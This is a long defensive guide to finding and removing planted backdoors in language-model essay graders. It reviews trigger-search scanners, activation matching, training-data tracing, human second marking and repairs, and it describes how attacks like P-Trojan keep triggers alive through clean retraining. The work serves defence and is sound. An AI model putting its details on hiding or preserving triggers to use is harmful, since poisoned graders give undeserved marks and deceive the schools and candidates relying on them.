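A chatbot's answers are open-ended, so a tester has no short list of them to search through. Li, Yang and colleagues call this the hardest version of the problem. They later got around part of it by measuring only the length of the text. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), they planted backdoors that made models write long summaries when the user had asked for short ones. On legal cases, the triggered summaries were six to seven times as long as they should have been.

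The search looked for text that made the summary longer, and it penalized words like "detailed" that are explicit requests for length. It flagged 8 to 10 of every 10 poisoned models and 0 to 3 of every 10 clean ones. Without the penalty, it flagged 7 to 10 of every 10 clean models.

This is encouraging for graders that write comments before giving a mark. The mark is also a single number, so a program can read it off the end of a longer text. The computing time looks manageable too. For a model with 8 billion weights, the published timings work out to two to three days on one graphics card, with about four-fifths of that spent on calibration.

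The researchers calibrate the search on copies of the suspect model. They plant a known trigger in some copies, train the others only on clean examples, and choose the settings that tell the two groups apart. This step is worth copying, and it would also show a school whether the search can find a backdoor in its own grader.

### Making the model repeat its training data

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on language models memorising some of their training text. The tester needs the model's weights, but doesn't need the training data, a clean model or any knowledge of what the backdoor does.

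The scanner first gives the model only the special markers that its chat format puts around messages. Poisoned models respond with fragments of their training data, and these match the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings from the fragments and ranks them by three signs of a trigger:

- The model pays attention to the string almost independently of the rest of the prompt.
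- The string makes the output much more predictable.
- Parts or damaged copies of the string also work.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the third sign. The researchers planted the trigger "BadMagic" in a Llama 2 model to make it answer harmful requests. The full word worked in 35 of 50 attempts, "BadMag" in 33 and "Magic" in 18. Comparing these results with the rate without any trigger would show how much of the effect the fragments caused.

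Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, including some trained with adapters. It reports a low false-alarm rate but gives no figure in its post. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models that wrote insecure code. Insecure code is a harder case because it can be written in many ways. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger always leads to one fixed response, as it would in a grader with a backdoor that always gives a 5.

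Other features of a grader are less favourable to the scanner. The school's training program rewards the model for predicting the mark, not for reproducing the essay, so the model may have memorised little of the planted text. Predictable output may also be a weak sign of a trigger, because a grader that chooses among six marks is often fairly sure of its answer anyway. According to *ToxScreen*, the scanner assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt, but a student could put the Tuesday phrase anywhere in an essay. Nobody has published a test on a grader that shows how much these features matter.

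### Comparing the grader with a matched copy

Neither of these searches suits a trigger with no fixed words, such as an opinion. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) takes a different approach, which requires the suspect model's weights, a public model that the tester believes is clean, and around 10,000 ordinary prompts.

She fine-tunes the clean model until its activations match the suspect model's on the ordinary prompts. These prompts don't set off the backdoor, so the clean model learns only the suspect model's normal behaviour. She then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

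In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the two models on 518 groups of prompts, which another language model had written without knowing about any backdoor. The Harry Potter group showed the largest difference, even though its prompts didn't express the obsession that triggered the quotation. The method is useful mainly because the tester's prompts only have to be close to the trigger.

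The method gave a useful ranking for all eight backdoored models. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect and a random order would have scored about 0.2 to 0.3. The researchers chose a few of the prompt groups for their closeness to a trigger, which makes the task easier than a real audit. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The method produces a ranked list rather than a verdict, so it has no false-alarm rate. Even a clean model will have something at the top of its list, and a person has to decide whether it matters. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find an arbitrary string from ordinary prompts, because no other text is close to such a string in meaning. The method would probably be poorly suited to finding the Tuesday phrase, but much better suited to detecting a grader that rewarded praise for a particular politician.

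They also tried Microsoft's idea on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data. Their own method strengthened that evidence, so a tester may learn more by using both.

### Neuron-level search

Li, Han and colleagues propose a method that searches over tokens for a trigger. It starts with three exclamation marks and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to choose promising replacements. The search aims to find a string that makes the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one. The program then compares activations with and without the string to locate the neurons involved, so that they can be suppressed as a step towards repair.

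To search for a trigger, the tester needs the model's weights and two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Across five models, the strings found by the search worked about as well as the real triggers. For Llama 3.1, the average success rate was 81.7% with the found strings and 81.1% with the real triggers. Most of the found strings were gibberish and looked little or nothing like the real trigger.

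This has two weaknesses as a test for poisoning. The program accepts a string if it reaches 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a real tester wouldn't know. More seriously, strings like those in *GradingAttack* also work on models that nobody has poisoned. Li, Han and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about how to repair a model known to be poisoned than about how to tell whether a model is poisoned.

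### ToxScreen

These studies used different models and triggers, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. *ToxScreen* is the broadest attempt at a common test. It contains about 800 backdoored models in six sizes, and every configuration has a matching clean model. Most of the backdoored models were trained on data that was 10% poisoned.

The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase that gives the year as 2027, a set of names for Joe Biden, and a Gen Z writing style. In some models, discussing a certain person in the prompt is enough to trigger the planted behaviour. The planted behaviours include answering harmful requests and giving the false "safe" labels described earlier, which is the behaviour closest to grading.

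The tester in *ToxScreen* has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, as a school would if it were worried about undeserved 5s. She doesn't have the training data or a clean model. The researchers tried two main ways of finding the trigger:

- **Look-up.** They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, tried each entry on about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often they produced the bad behaviour.
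- **Gradient search.** They let a program build a string token by token, much as Li, Han and colleagues did.

The look-up ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 comparisons and in the top three in 17. The gradient searches never recovered it. They found generic strings that produced the bad behaviour without resembling the trigger.

The look-up had a large advantage, since the researchers had put the trigger on the list and tested it in the position where the model had learned it. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include a given token only 16% of the time. The result shows that a single-token trigger often stands out when tested. For longer phrases, the tester would still have to find the right candidate.

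Even when the list of candidates included the real trigger, false positives sometimes made it hard to identify. In one poisoned safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but this did not set it apart because 97% of random tokens also changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". In another model, the trigger ranked 345th. The researchers could remove most of the false positives by measuring how strongly each candidate disrupted the link between the model's weights and its usual behaviour, because planted triggers disrupted it more than generic strings did. They describe this measurement for refusals and for the tone of an answer, so a school would need a version for marks.

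Triggers based on meaning were easier to find by accident. One model learned to respond to various names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it, up to 97% of the time. A school that suspects a political trigger could therefore get some evidence by testing the names of a few well-known politicians.

The researchers also found that some backdoors changed a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10 points compared with a clean model otherwise trained the same way. They suggest treating this change as a warning sign, but the tester in their scenario has no such model for comparison.

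They think earlier studies often test defences unrealistically, by giving the tester a clean model from the same family or a set of trusted data. They also doubt that their own backdoors are the most worrying kind, because a dangerous trigger might depend on the model recognising its situation rather than on a few tokens. The first criticism applies less to a school, which usually has essays it trusts and can train a clean grader on them.

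| Method | What the tester needs | What she gets | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion with a penalty (*CSO-LLM*) | Weights and about 50 clean examples | A verdict and a likely phrase | 9–10 of 10 poisoned models caught, 0–1 of 10 clean ones flagged |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A ranked list of phrases | "Low" false-alarm rate, with no figure in the post |
| Activation matching | Weights, a clean public model and about 10,000 prompts | A ranked list of prompts | Better than a random order for all eight backdoored models |
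| Neuron-level search | Weights, with harmful and harmless prompts | Strings that act like the trigger | Strings about as effective as the trigger |
| Look-up (*ToxScreen*) | The model's answers and a list that contains the trigger | A ranked list of candidates | Trigger first in 14 of 28 comparisons |

### What a short list of marks gains

Of these methods, inversion with a penalty seems the best fit for the student's backdoor. The tester can start with the 5 and search for text that makes the grader more likely to give that mark to weak essays. She can also track the probability of a 5, which can show progress before the mark changes. For example, a phrase might raise that probability from 2% to 10% while the printed mark stays at 1.

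The penalty also makes sense for grading. Adding a good argument to a weak essay should move the model's activations towards those of a strong essay, while adding a phrase about Tuesdays should raise the mark without moving them that way.

No one seems to have tried this on a grader, though, and it might work less well there for several reasons. Marks have an order, unlike topics, so text that pushes essays towards a 5 may also push them towards a 4, and the 5 may stand out less. Essays are far longer than the texts in the experiments. The candidate text also has to go inside the essay, where a student could put it, whereas the *CSO-LLM* search adds it at the end of the prompt.

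The longest trigger in those tests had three tokens, while the Tuesday phrase has five words. The search builds a phrase one token at a time, so at least one of the phrase's tokens must have some effect alone to make the first list of 20. In Raghuram and colleagues' experiments, "seriously" alone worked on 21% of short reviews, which would give the search a promising start. If "Tuesday" had no effect alone, the search might never reach the full phrase.

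An alarm wouldn't prove poisoning either, so the school would still have to run the phrase through graders trained on trusted data.

### An audit for a grader the school can open

A technician with the weights could combine these methods in one audit:

1. Collect 200 weak essays that two teachers have each marked 2 or lower. Use half for the search and keep the other half back.
2. Plant a known, harmless phrase in a few copies of the grader, fine-tune a few more on clean essays, and run the search on all of them. If it misses the known phrase, finding nothing in the real grader means very little. Delete the poisoned copies afterwards.
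3. Run the fast version of the search on the real grader for all six marks, then the slow version, which can return a readable phrase.
4. Put the best 20 candidates into the 100 essays kept back. Grade those essays with the real grader and with at least three graders trained on trusted data.
5. Use activation matching to compare the grader with a clean model on groups of essays that differ in topic, opinion, style and length.
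6. Write down which tokens, phrase lengths and positions the search covered.

Step 1 keeps some essays back because a long search can find text that happens to work only on the essays used in the search. The record in step 6 keeps later readers from taking "we found no trigger" to mean "there is no trigger."

### An audit for a grader the buyer can't open

A customer who can only submit essays and receive marks can still compare marks, but can't use any of the methods that need the model's weights. Microsoft says its scanner doesn't work on models available only through an online service.

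She first needs to train a *reference grader* on essays and marks that she trusts, preferably starting from a different company's base model. It has to be unlikely to contain the same backdoor, but it doesn't have to be as good as the vendor's grader.

Next, she takes 100 weak essays and makes several versions of each, changing one thing at a time. One version might praise a certain politician, another might use an archaic style, and another might repeat the essay to double its length. She submits every version to both graders and calculates:

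$$D=(V'-V)-(R'-R)$$

V and V′ are the vendor's average marks before and after the change, and R and R′ are the reference grader's. Subtracting the reference grader's change allows for ordinary reactions to style or length. With invented marks, the results might look like this:

| Version of the 100 essays | Vendor's grader | Reference grader | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | 1.5 | – |
| Archaic style | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
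| Text repeated | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Praise for one politician | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Both graders overrate repeated text, which is a flaw but not a sign of a backdoor. The vendor's grader's response to praise for the politician needs an explanation, since it could come from a backdoor or from a bias learned from honest but partisan markers. To help tell which, the buyer should test praise for other politicians and ask teachers to re-mark some of the changed essays.

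She should also submit some essays several times to see how much the marks vary by chance. If she sends the test essays through ordinary accounts, mixed with real coursework, the vendor can't give them special treatment.

This comparison works only for features she thinks of, but she can test single words more systematically. *CSO-LLM* counted about 58,000 English tokens in one model's vocabulary. If she adds 20 of them to each weak essay, 2,900 essays cover the list. When an essay's mark jumps, she can split its 20 words into halves and test again, and about five rounds will identify the word. Parts of longer triggers sometimes work too, so this might also catch a phrase. If a word worked only 21% of the time, as "seriously" did, she would have to try it in five different essays for a 69% chance of seeing an effect. Nobody has published a test of this procedure on a grader, and the 20 added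 words could interfere with a trigger that depends on its position.

The buyer can't test every three-word phrase, since 58,000 tokens allow almost 200 trillion of them. She can, however, estimate how often ordinary essays trigger inflated marks accidentally. If she submits 3,000 randomly chosen ordinary essays and none gets a badly inflated mark, she can be 95% confident that this happens to fewer than one ordinary essay in 1,000. This test doesn't measure the risk from a student who knows the phrase.

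That gap is a reason to ask the vendor for documents. The most useful ones would give:

- the base model's name, version and source
- where the training essays came from, who could set their marks, and whether customers' corrections go back into training
- the method and results of any search for triggers, including the phrase lengths and positions it covered
- the search's results on copies with a known backdoor and on clean copies
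- a version number for every mark, so that the buyer knows which grader the audit covered

A vendor that has only measured accuracy won't have the third and fourth items, and the buyer should treat their absence as a missing test rather than a clean result. If the vendor won't share the weights, the contract can let an independent auditor run the search on the vendor's computers and report only the findings to the buyer.

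## Watching live grades and repairing a poisoned grader

Even if no test finds a trigger, the board can catch a backdoor by watching the marks. In the exam of 10,000 scripts, 20 candidates used the Tuesday phrase to turn a 2 into a 5. If people re-mark a random 5% of the scripts, their sample will include one of the 20 on average, with a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none.

All 20 false marks are 5s, so it makes more sense to second-mark every script with a 5. If 8% of the scripts have that mark, the job looks like this:

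| Scripts marked twice | Number | Hours, at ten minutes each | How many of the 20 they include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 500 | 83 | 1 on average, and none 36% of the time |
| Random 14% | 1,400 | 233 | 3 on average, and none 5% of the time |
| Every 5 | 800 | 133 | All 20 |

In the version of the exam worked out earlier, only 520 scripts had a 5, so checking them all would take barely longer than checking the random 5%.

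This check fails if the trigger produces a 4. In that case, 1,520 scripts would have a 4, and a random sample of 200 of them would miss all 20 cheats about 6% of the time, so it is worth also checking a few hundred scripts with other good marks. Triggers that lower marks are a smaller worry here because the students they hurt have a reason to appeal.

Sending the grader's least confident marks to a human, as Texas does, helps with ordinary mistakes but probably not with a planted trigger, because the trigger raises the grader's confidence in its answer. The toy grader gave the weak essay with the trigger phrase a 95% chance of a 5.

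### An independent second marker

The best second marker is a person who knows the subject and hasn't seen the first mark. If she sees a 5 before she starts reading, she may look for reasons to agree with it.

A second model is cheaper, but one trained on the same folder would probably repeat the false 5s. A model not trained on the folder could also learn to give 5s for the phrase if the board saved money by training it on marks that the live grader gave last year. Those marks include the false 5s, each on a script that contains the phrase.

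The second model therefore needs its own training essays, marked by people, and preferably a base model from another developer. When it disagrees with the grader by three marks, a person should decide which is right.

### Surprising marks and shared phrases

If the board doesn't have time to re-mark every 5 before results day, it can start with the candidates whose 5 is most surprising given their other marks.

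Suppose marks on other papers have a correlation of 0.7 with the essay mark. In the invented exam, a prediction based on them would then typically be wrong by about 0.86 of a mark. A candidate with a predicted mark of 2.2 who gets a 5 has beaten the prediction by more than three times that error. If the errors follow a bell curve, about six honest candidates in 10,000 would beat their predictions by that much. Some people write an unusually good essay or were ill for the other papers, so a surprising mark is only a reason to read the script.

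The other marks have to come from people or from multiple-choice papers. If the same grader marked everything, a candidate who used the phrase on every paper would get high marks throughout, and none would look surprising.

Once second markers have found a few false 5s, a program can look for phrases that those scripts share and few others contain. Suppose they have found three, all containing the Tuesday phrase, which appears in 30 of the 10,000 scripts (the 20 cheats' and ten innocent ones). The chance that three random scripts all contain a phrase this rare is 0.003³, or about one in 37 million. Even if the program tests a million such phrases, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. The calculation assumes the scripts are independent, so the program should leave out the words of the exam question and quotations from set books. If no phrase turns up, the technician can compare the scripts'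 style, topic and length.

### Automatic filters

Software that screened each essay before grading would avoid a lot of second marking. Tong and colleagues tried three filters on the poisoned judge from *BadJudge*, but none was usable.

ONION, which looks for out-of-place words, flagged 94% of the answers that contained the rare-word trigger. It also flagged 82.5% of the clean answers, which would mean more than 8,000 false alarms at an exam board. BKI looks for words that cause abrupt changes in a model's activations. It flagged none of the answers with rare-word or style triggers, about half of those with sentence-structure triggers, and 20% of the clean answers.

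For the third filter, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model checked whether the judge's written comments matched its score. The poisoning had changed only the scores in the training data, so the researchers hoped the comments on a bad answer would still be critical. The filter flagged 26% of the answers with the rare word and 77.5% of the clean ones.

The filter flagged clean answers three times as often as triggered ones, which is odd, and the prompt in the appendix may explain why. Under the instruction, the model should answer "yes" when the comment contradicts the score, but several of the worked examples use "yes" for agreement and "no" for contradiction. If the model followed the examples, the real figures are roughly the reverse: 74% of the rare-word answers caught and 22.5% of the clean ones flagged. This is a guess, but a school whose grader writes comments could run the same check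 cheaply with a corrected prompt.

Paraphrasing every essay before grading would break up many trigger phrases. Tong and colleagues reject defences like this because they can unfairly alter honest work. Paraphrasing would also be useless for essays marked on their language.

### Freezing the grader and falling back

If deleting a phrase lowers several grades from 5 to 2, and the phrase has no effect on graders trained on trusted data, the board should treat the case as a security incident. Deleting the sixty essays and retraining immediately would destroy much of the evidence.

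The technician should first stop the grader, hold back any unpublished results and turn off automatic retraining. She should then copy the model, the adapter, the prompt, the training folder, the logs and the marked scripts, and give the hashes of the copies to somebody outside the office, such as a trustee. The board should lock the account that added the essays and replace any key that account could access. As few people as possible should know the trigger phrase until the poisoned grader is out of use.

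To mark the remaining scripts, the board can go back to the last version of the grader trained before the planted essays arrived. Those essays may have arrived months before anyone noticed a false mark, so if the logs can't date the tampering, people should do the marking. Marking 10,000 scripts at ten minutes each takes 1,667 hours, or about 14 working days for 20 markers who each mark for six hours a day. A board that hasn't planned for a three-week delay to its results may be tempted to keep using the poisoned grader.

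### Tracing a bad mark to its training examples

The board also needs to find out which training examples caused the false marks. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, describe CodeTracer, a tool that traces bad suggestions from code completion models back to the training examples that caused them. In their scenario, somebody has poisoned a model so that it suggests insecure code after a certain cue, and a user has reported one of the bad suggestions. The investigator has only that report and the training files.

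CodeTracer works in three stages. First, a language model (GPT-4.1 by default) reads the bad suggestion and writes a structured summary of what makes it unsafe, including a short piece of the offending code. The second stage narrows the search. A program divides every training file into functions, turns each function into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives the file a score:

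$$H(c,d)=\max_{i}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(f(c),\,f(d_i)\big)$$

Here c is the offending code, d is a training file, dᵢ is its i-th function, f turns code into a list of numbers, and sim measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The score depends only on the most similar function, so harmless code elsewhere in the file doesn't lower it. The program keeps the 500 highest-scoring files. In the third stage, the language model compares each of these files with the summary and outputs yes or no for whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

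Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. They tried eight attacks on each of three kinds of insecure code. They report a miss rate below 0.03, although a few entries in their table are exactly 0.03. Most of the other tracing methods they tried missed more than half of the poisoned files. Tracing a case took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. The attacks succeeded between 17% and 89% of the time before tracing, and 3% of the time or less after the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had found.

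CodeTracer's false alarms matter more than the paper's rounded rate of 0.00 suggests. It wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. That is a tiny share of 80,000, but in the tests with 20 poisoned files, more than half of the flagged files were clean, and in the worst case nearly four in five were. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* adds that a low false-alarm rate means little unless the clean files include code that resembles the poisoned code. A flag is a reason to inspect a file, but at a school it would not be enough to accuse the teacher whose name is on it.

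CodeTracer would need large changes to work on essays. An insecure code suggestion resembles the poisoned files that caused it, but the grader's bad output is only a score of 5, which has no text to match. The summary would have to be based on the suspicious essay instead, and a search for similar text would mostly find other essays about the same book. The search would work better if it compared sentences instead of whole essays, and if it started from several suspicious essays and kept only what they have in common.

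The yes-or-no question in the third stage would also have to change. The closest equivalent is whether the training essay deserves its mark, but the school could have checked that by re-marking the essays before training, and this check would miss clean-label poison.

If the board already knows the phrase, a text search will find the sixty essays in seconds. Tracing by similarity would be more useful for a style or an opinion, but nobody seems to have tested it on a grader. In either case, the technician can confirm the cause by training a few graders without the suspect essays and a few others without the same number of randomly chosen essays marked 5. If the effect disappears only in the first group, the suspect essays caused it. She should be able to find the account that added them in the logs, and she should set aside everything else from that account, since it may contain a second phrase.

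### Re-marking and correcting results

A person needs to mark the 30 scripts that contain the phrase. The board can mix these scripts with 70 ordinary ones, without saying which are which, so that the markers don't expect a weak essay. If there may be another trigger phrase, the board should also re-mark every script that any poisoned version of the grader gave a 5, including versions used in earlier exams.

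The 20 cheats then go back to about a 2, while a candidate who wrote the phrase by chance in an essay worth a 4 gets a 4. Everyone whose mark falls should receive the new mark, the reason for the change, and a chance to appeal to a marker who hasn't seen the script. A board whose reviews can only raise scores, as in Texas, needs an exception for tampering and should write it before a case arises.

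Correcting the marks doesn't undo the decisions people based on them. Once the false 5s are gone, the board knows which honest candidates lost out in the scholarship draw, and it may have to pay for extra scholarships if the winners have already started their courses. Universities and employers that received a false mark need the corrected one.

### Hearing the candidates

A board should decide whether to correct a mark separately from whether anyone cheated. The re-marked script justifies a 2 but not an accusation, because about ten of the 30 people who wrote the phrase didn't know what it did.

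Before reaching a finding, the board should show each candidate the evidence and listen to their explanation. The same odd phrase in one candidate's essays on three unrelated subjects would be hard to explain innocently. Somebody other than the technician should decide, because she may be defending her own system.

The board should also consider whether someone is framing a candidate. Gao and colleagues warn that an attacker could fool CodeTracer with invented reports of bad outputs, and they suggest having a person screen the reports. At a school, a student could tell a rival that the trigger phrase impresses examiners, then report the rival for using it.

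### Repairs tested on a poisoned judge

The live model still contains the backdoor after all this. The board can train a new grader or try to repair the old one. Tong and colleagues tried three repairs on their 1-to-5 judge, in the version where the attacker had full control and used a rare word:

| Repair | Triggered answers given a 5 | Average score for triggered answers | Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers |
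|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 4.90 | 45.0% |
| Examples of good grading in the prompt | 75.0% | 4.65 | 25.0% |
| Further training on clean data | 6.25% | 2.79 | 35.0% |
| Merging two models | 0% | 1.62 | 53.8% |
| The judge before poisoning | 0% | 1.51 | 42.5% |

Putting five graded examples in the prompt barely helped. Further training on clean data seemed to work when measured only by the number of 5s, but the average score stayed more than a mark above the unpoisoned judge's. Some bad answers must still have received inflated scores below 5. A school that retests a repaired grader should therefore compare average marks as well as the number of 5s.

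Merging means averaging the weights of two models that started from the same base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_A+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_B$$

One of the models scored single answers and the other picked the better of two. Both were poisoned, which makes the result surprising. Tong and colleagues attribute it to dilution, citing earlier work on merging, but this explanation fits best when one model is clean. Averaging two poisoned copies of the toy grader would leave the trigger weight at 6.9. Perhaps the two judges stored the backdoor in different places because they had learned different tasks.

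Merging worked less well when the model compared pairs of answers. The merged model still chose the attacker's answer 58.8% of the time, down from 95% but far above the 22.5% before poisoning. Finding none in 80 answers is also consistent with a true rate of almost 4%. A school with a second grader built on the same base model could try merging, but it shouldn't expect 0% every time.

### Why clean training is unreliable

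Training the toy grader on additional honest essays without the phrase would leave the backdoor untouched. In a real model, the same weights are used for many tasks, so clean training can damage the backdoor by accident. The amount of damage varies a lot between experiments.

Clean retraining removed the backdoor from the paper reviewer in *AutoBackdoor*. Retraining was much less effective for Iwahana and colleagues. After they trained poisoned Llama-3.1-8B models to refuse harmful requests, the triggers still worked 24% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of trigger.

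Clean training has also worked poorly on other kinds of models. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, it left the success rate above 83% for five of six attacks on one model. On another model it defeated one attack, but a score for ordinary performance fell from 84 to 9. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studies search models. On one set of questions, the trigger caused a 28-point gap between clean and triggered results. The gap was still at least 28 points after up to 30 passes over 27,500 clean examples, with and without pruning (deleting some of the weights).

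In the experiments by Iwahana and colleagues, these backdoors survived retraining even though nobody had designed them to resist it. P-Trojan, an attack described by Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, is designed to do so. The attacker chooses the trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning the honest task change the model in similar directions. Later clean training then tends to reinforce the backdoor.

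The researchers poisoned three small models on film reviews, trained them again on clean reviews, and then trained them on programming and maths. After the clean reviews, ordinary rare-word triggers kept between 0% and 70% of their original success rate. P-Trojan kept 100% in all three models at that stage, and 99% to 100% after the programming and maths.

The headline figure comes from models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than most graders would have. The attacker also controlled the model before its release, so this is a danger for a school that downloads one, and much less so for a school whose only problem is a student tampering with its training data. Clean film reviews were also mixed into the programming and maths training to keep the models good at reviews. Without them, P-Trojan's success rate in the one model tested fell to 67%, although accuracy on ordinary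 reviews fell too.

This is a problem for a school that updates its grader every term, because the school would naturally include old essays to keep marks consistent. *MetaBackdoor* had already shown that a length trigger can survive retraining on an unrelated task.

### Removing a known phrase

A board that knows the phrase can use adversarial training against it. In the toy grader, suppose the sixty planted essays are gone and the technician trains on sixty correctly marked weak essays that contain the phrase. Because r is 0 and p is 0.95, each essay initially lowers the trigger weight by 0.95. After seven steps, the weight falls from 6.9 to about 1.0, and a weak essay with the phrase has a 5% chance of getting a 5.

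*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes editing the weights instead, so that the model answers a triggered prompt as though the trigger weren't there. The defender needs the weights and the trigger, but not the original training data or a clean copy of the model.

Both approaches could leave a second phrase working.

### Planting a second backdoor in order to remove the first

Iwahana and colleagues suggest a way to remove a backdoor when the defender doesn't know its trigger. The defender plants her own "dummy" backdoor, then removes it with further training. Since backdoors with the same purpose tend to affect a model's activations in similar ways, removing the dummy may remove the unknown one too.

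At a school, the technician would take weak essays, add a phrase she chose, label each one 5, and train the suspect grader on them. She would then train it on essays with her phrase and the correct marks. The researchers used 200 examples for each stage.

In their main test on Llama-3.1-8B, the unknown trigger's success rate fell from 84% to 1% when it was a random string, from 93% to 7% when it was a Shakespearean style, and from 78% to 2% when it was a sentence pattern. The model's general usefulness, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10, rose slightly in all three cases, while Mistral's dropped by about half a point. Another defence in their comparison, BEEAR, cut the random string's success rate to 8% but reduced Llama's usefulness from 5.3 to 1.6.

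The dummy has to have the same purpose as the unknown backdoor. When the dummy made the model insult users, removing it barely affected a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests. This is less of a problem for a grader than for a chatbot, because the technician can guess that the attacker wanted a 5. But nobody has tried the method on a grader. The results come from single runs with 99 test prompts, and the researchers didn't test attackers who knew about the defence. Somebody also has to make sure that the half-repaired grader, which contains both backdoors, never marks a real essay.

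*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments that tested the same idea on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals, and training it away removed almost all the rest. But when a model contained up to four backdoors, removing a known one removed only 52 of the 60 others. The result is useful, but eight backdoors survived, and a board couldn't tell whether one had also survived in its own grader.

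Many other removal methods exist. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* also tests one that edits adapters, and reports that all six attacks had a 0% success rate on both models afterwards. *Plato's Form* (2026) mentions a method that trains a small clean model and uses it to teach the poisoned one. A school with enough trusted essays to train the small model could probably use them to train a new grader instead.

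### Retrain when possible

If the board has clean data and a base model it trusts, it should train a new grader from that base. Starting from the poisoned version would carry the backdoor into the new grader. Retraining on 5,000 essays also takes little compute, and the school would probably spend far more time checking the essays than training on them.

In a clean training set, every essay should match a real submission, and someone should have re-marked every essay that was graded 5. Deleting the sixty essays that contain the phrase is not enough. If these checks leave only 2,000 essays, a slightly less accurate grader is better than one that may have a second trigger phrase. If the school doubts the base model, it should choose another, because training on clean essays can't be relied on to repair it.

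A school that can't retrain its grader, perhaps because a vendor owns the data, can use a removal method as a stopgap. While the school relies on this method, people should keep second-marking every piece of work the grader gives a 5. If the school can't do that, it should go back to human marking until the vendor supplies a new grader.

A repaired grader is a new model, so it needs a new entry in the register and the full set of tests. The technician should try the old phrase in at least 100 weak essays, at the beginning, middle and end, along with several close variants. If none of 100 essays containing one version of the phrase gets an inflated mark, she can be 95% confident that this version inflates the marks of fewer than about 3% of weak essays. She should then repeat the search for unknown triggers. She should also compare the grader's marks on ordinary essays with human marks, since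 several of the repairs above made a model worse at its job. She has to repeat these tests whenever anyone retrains the model.
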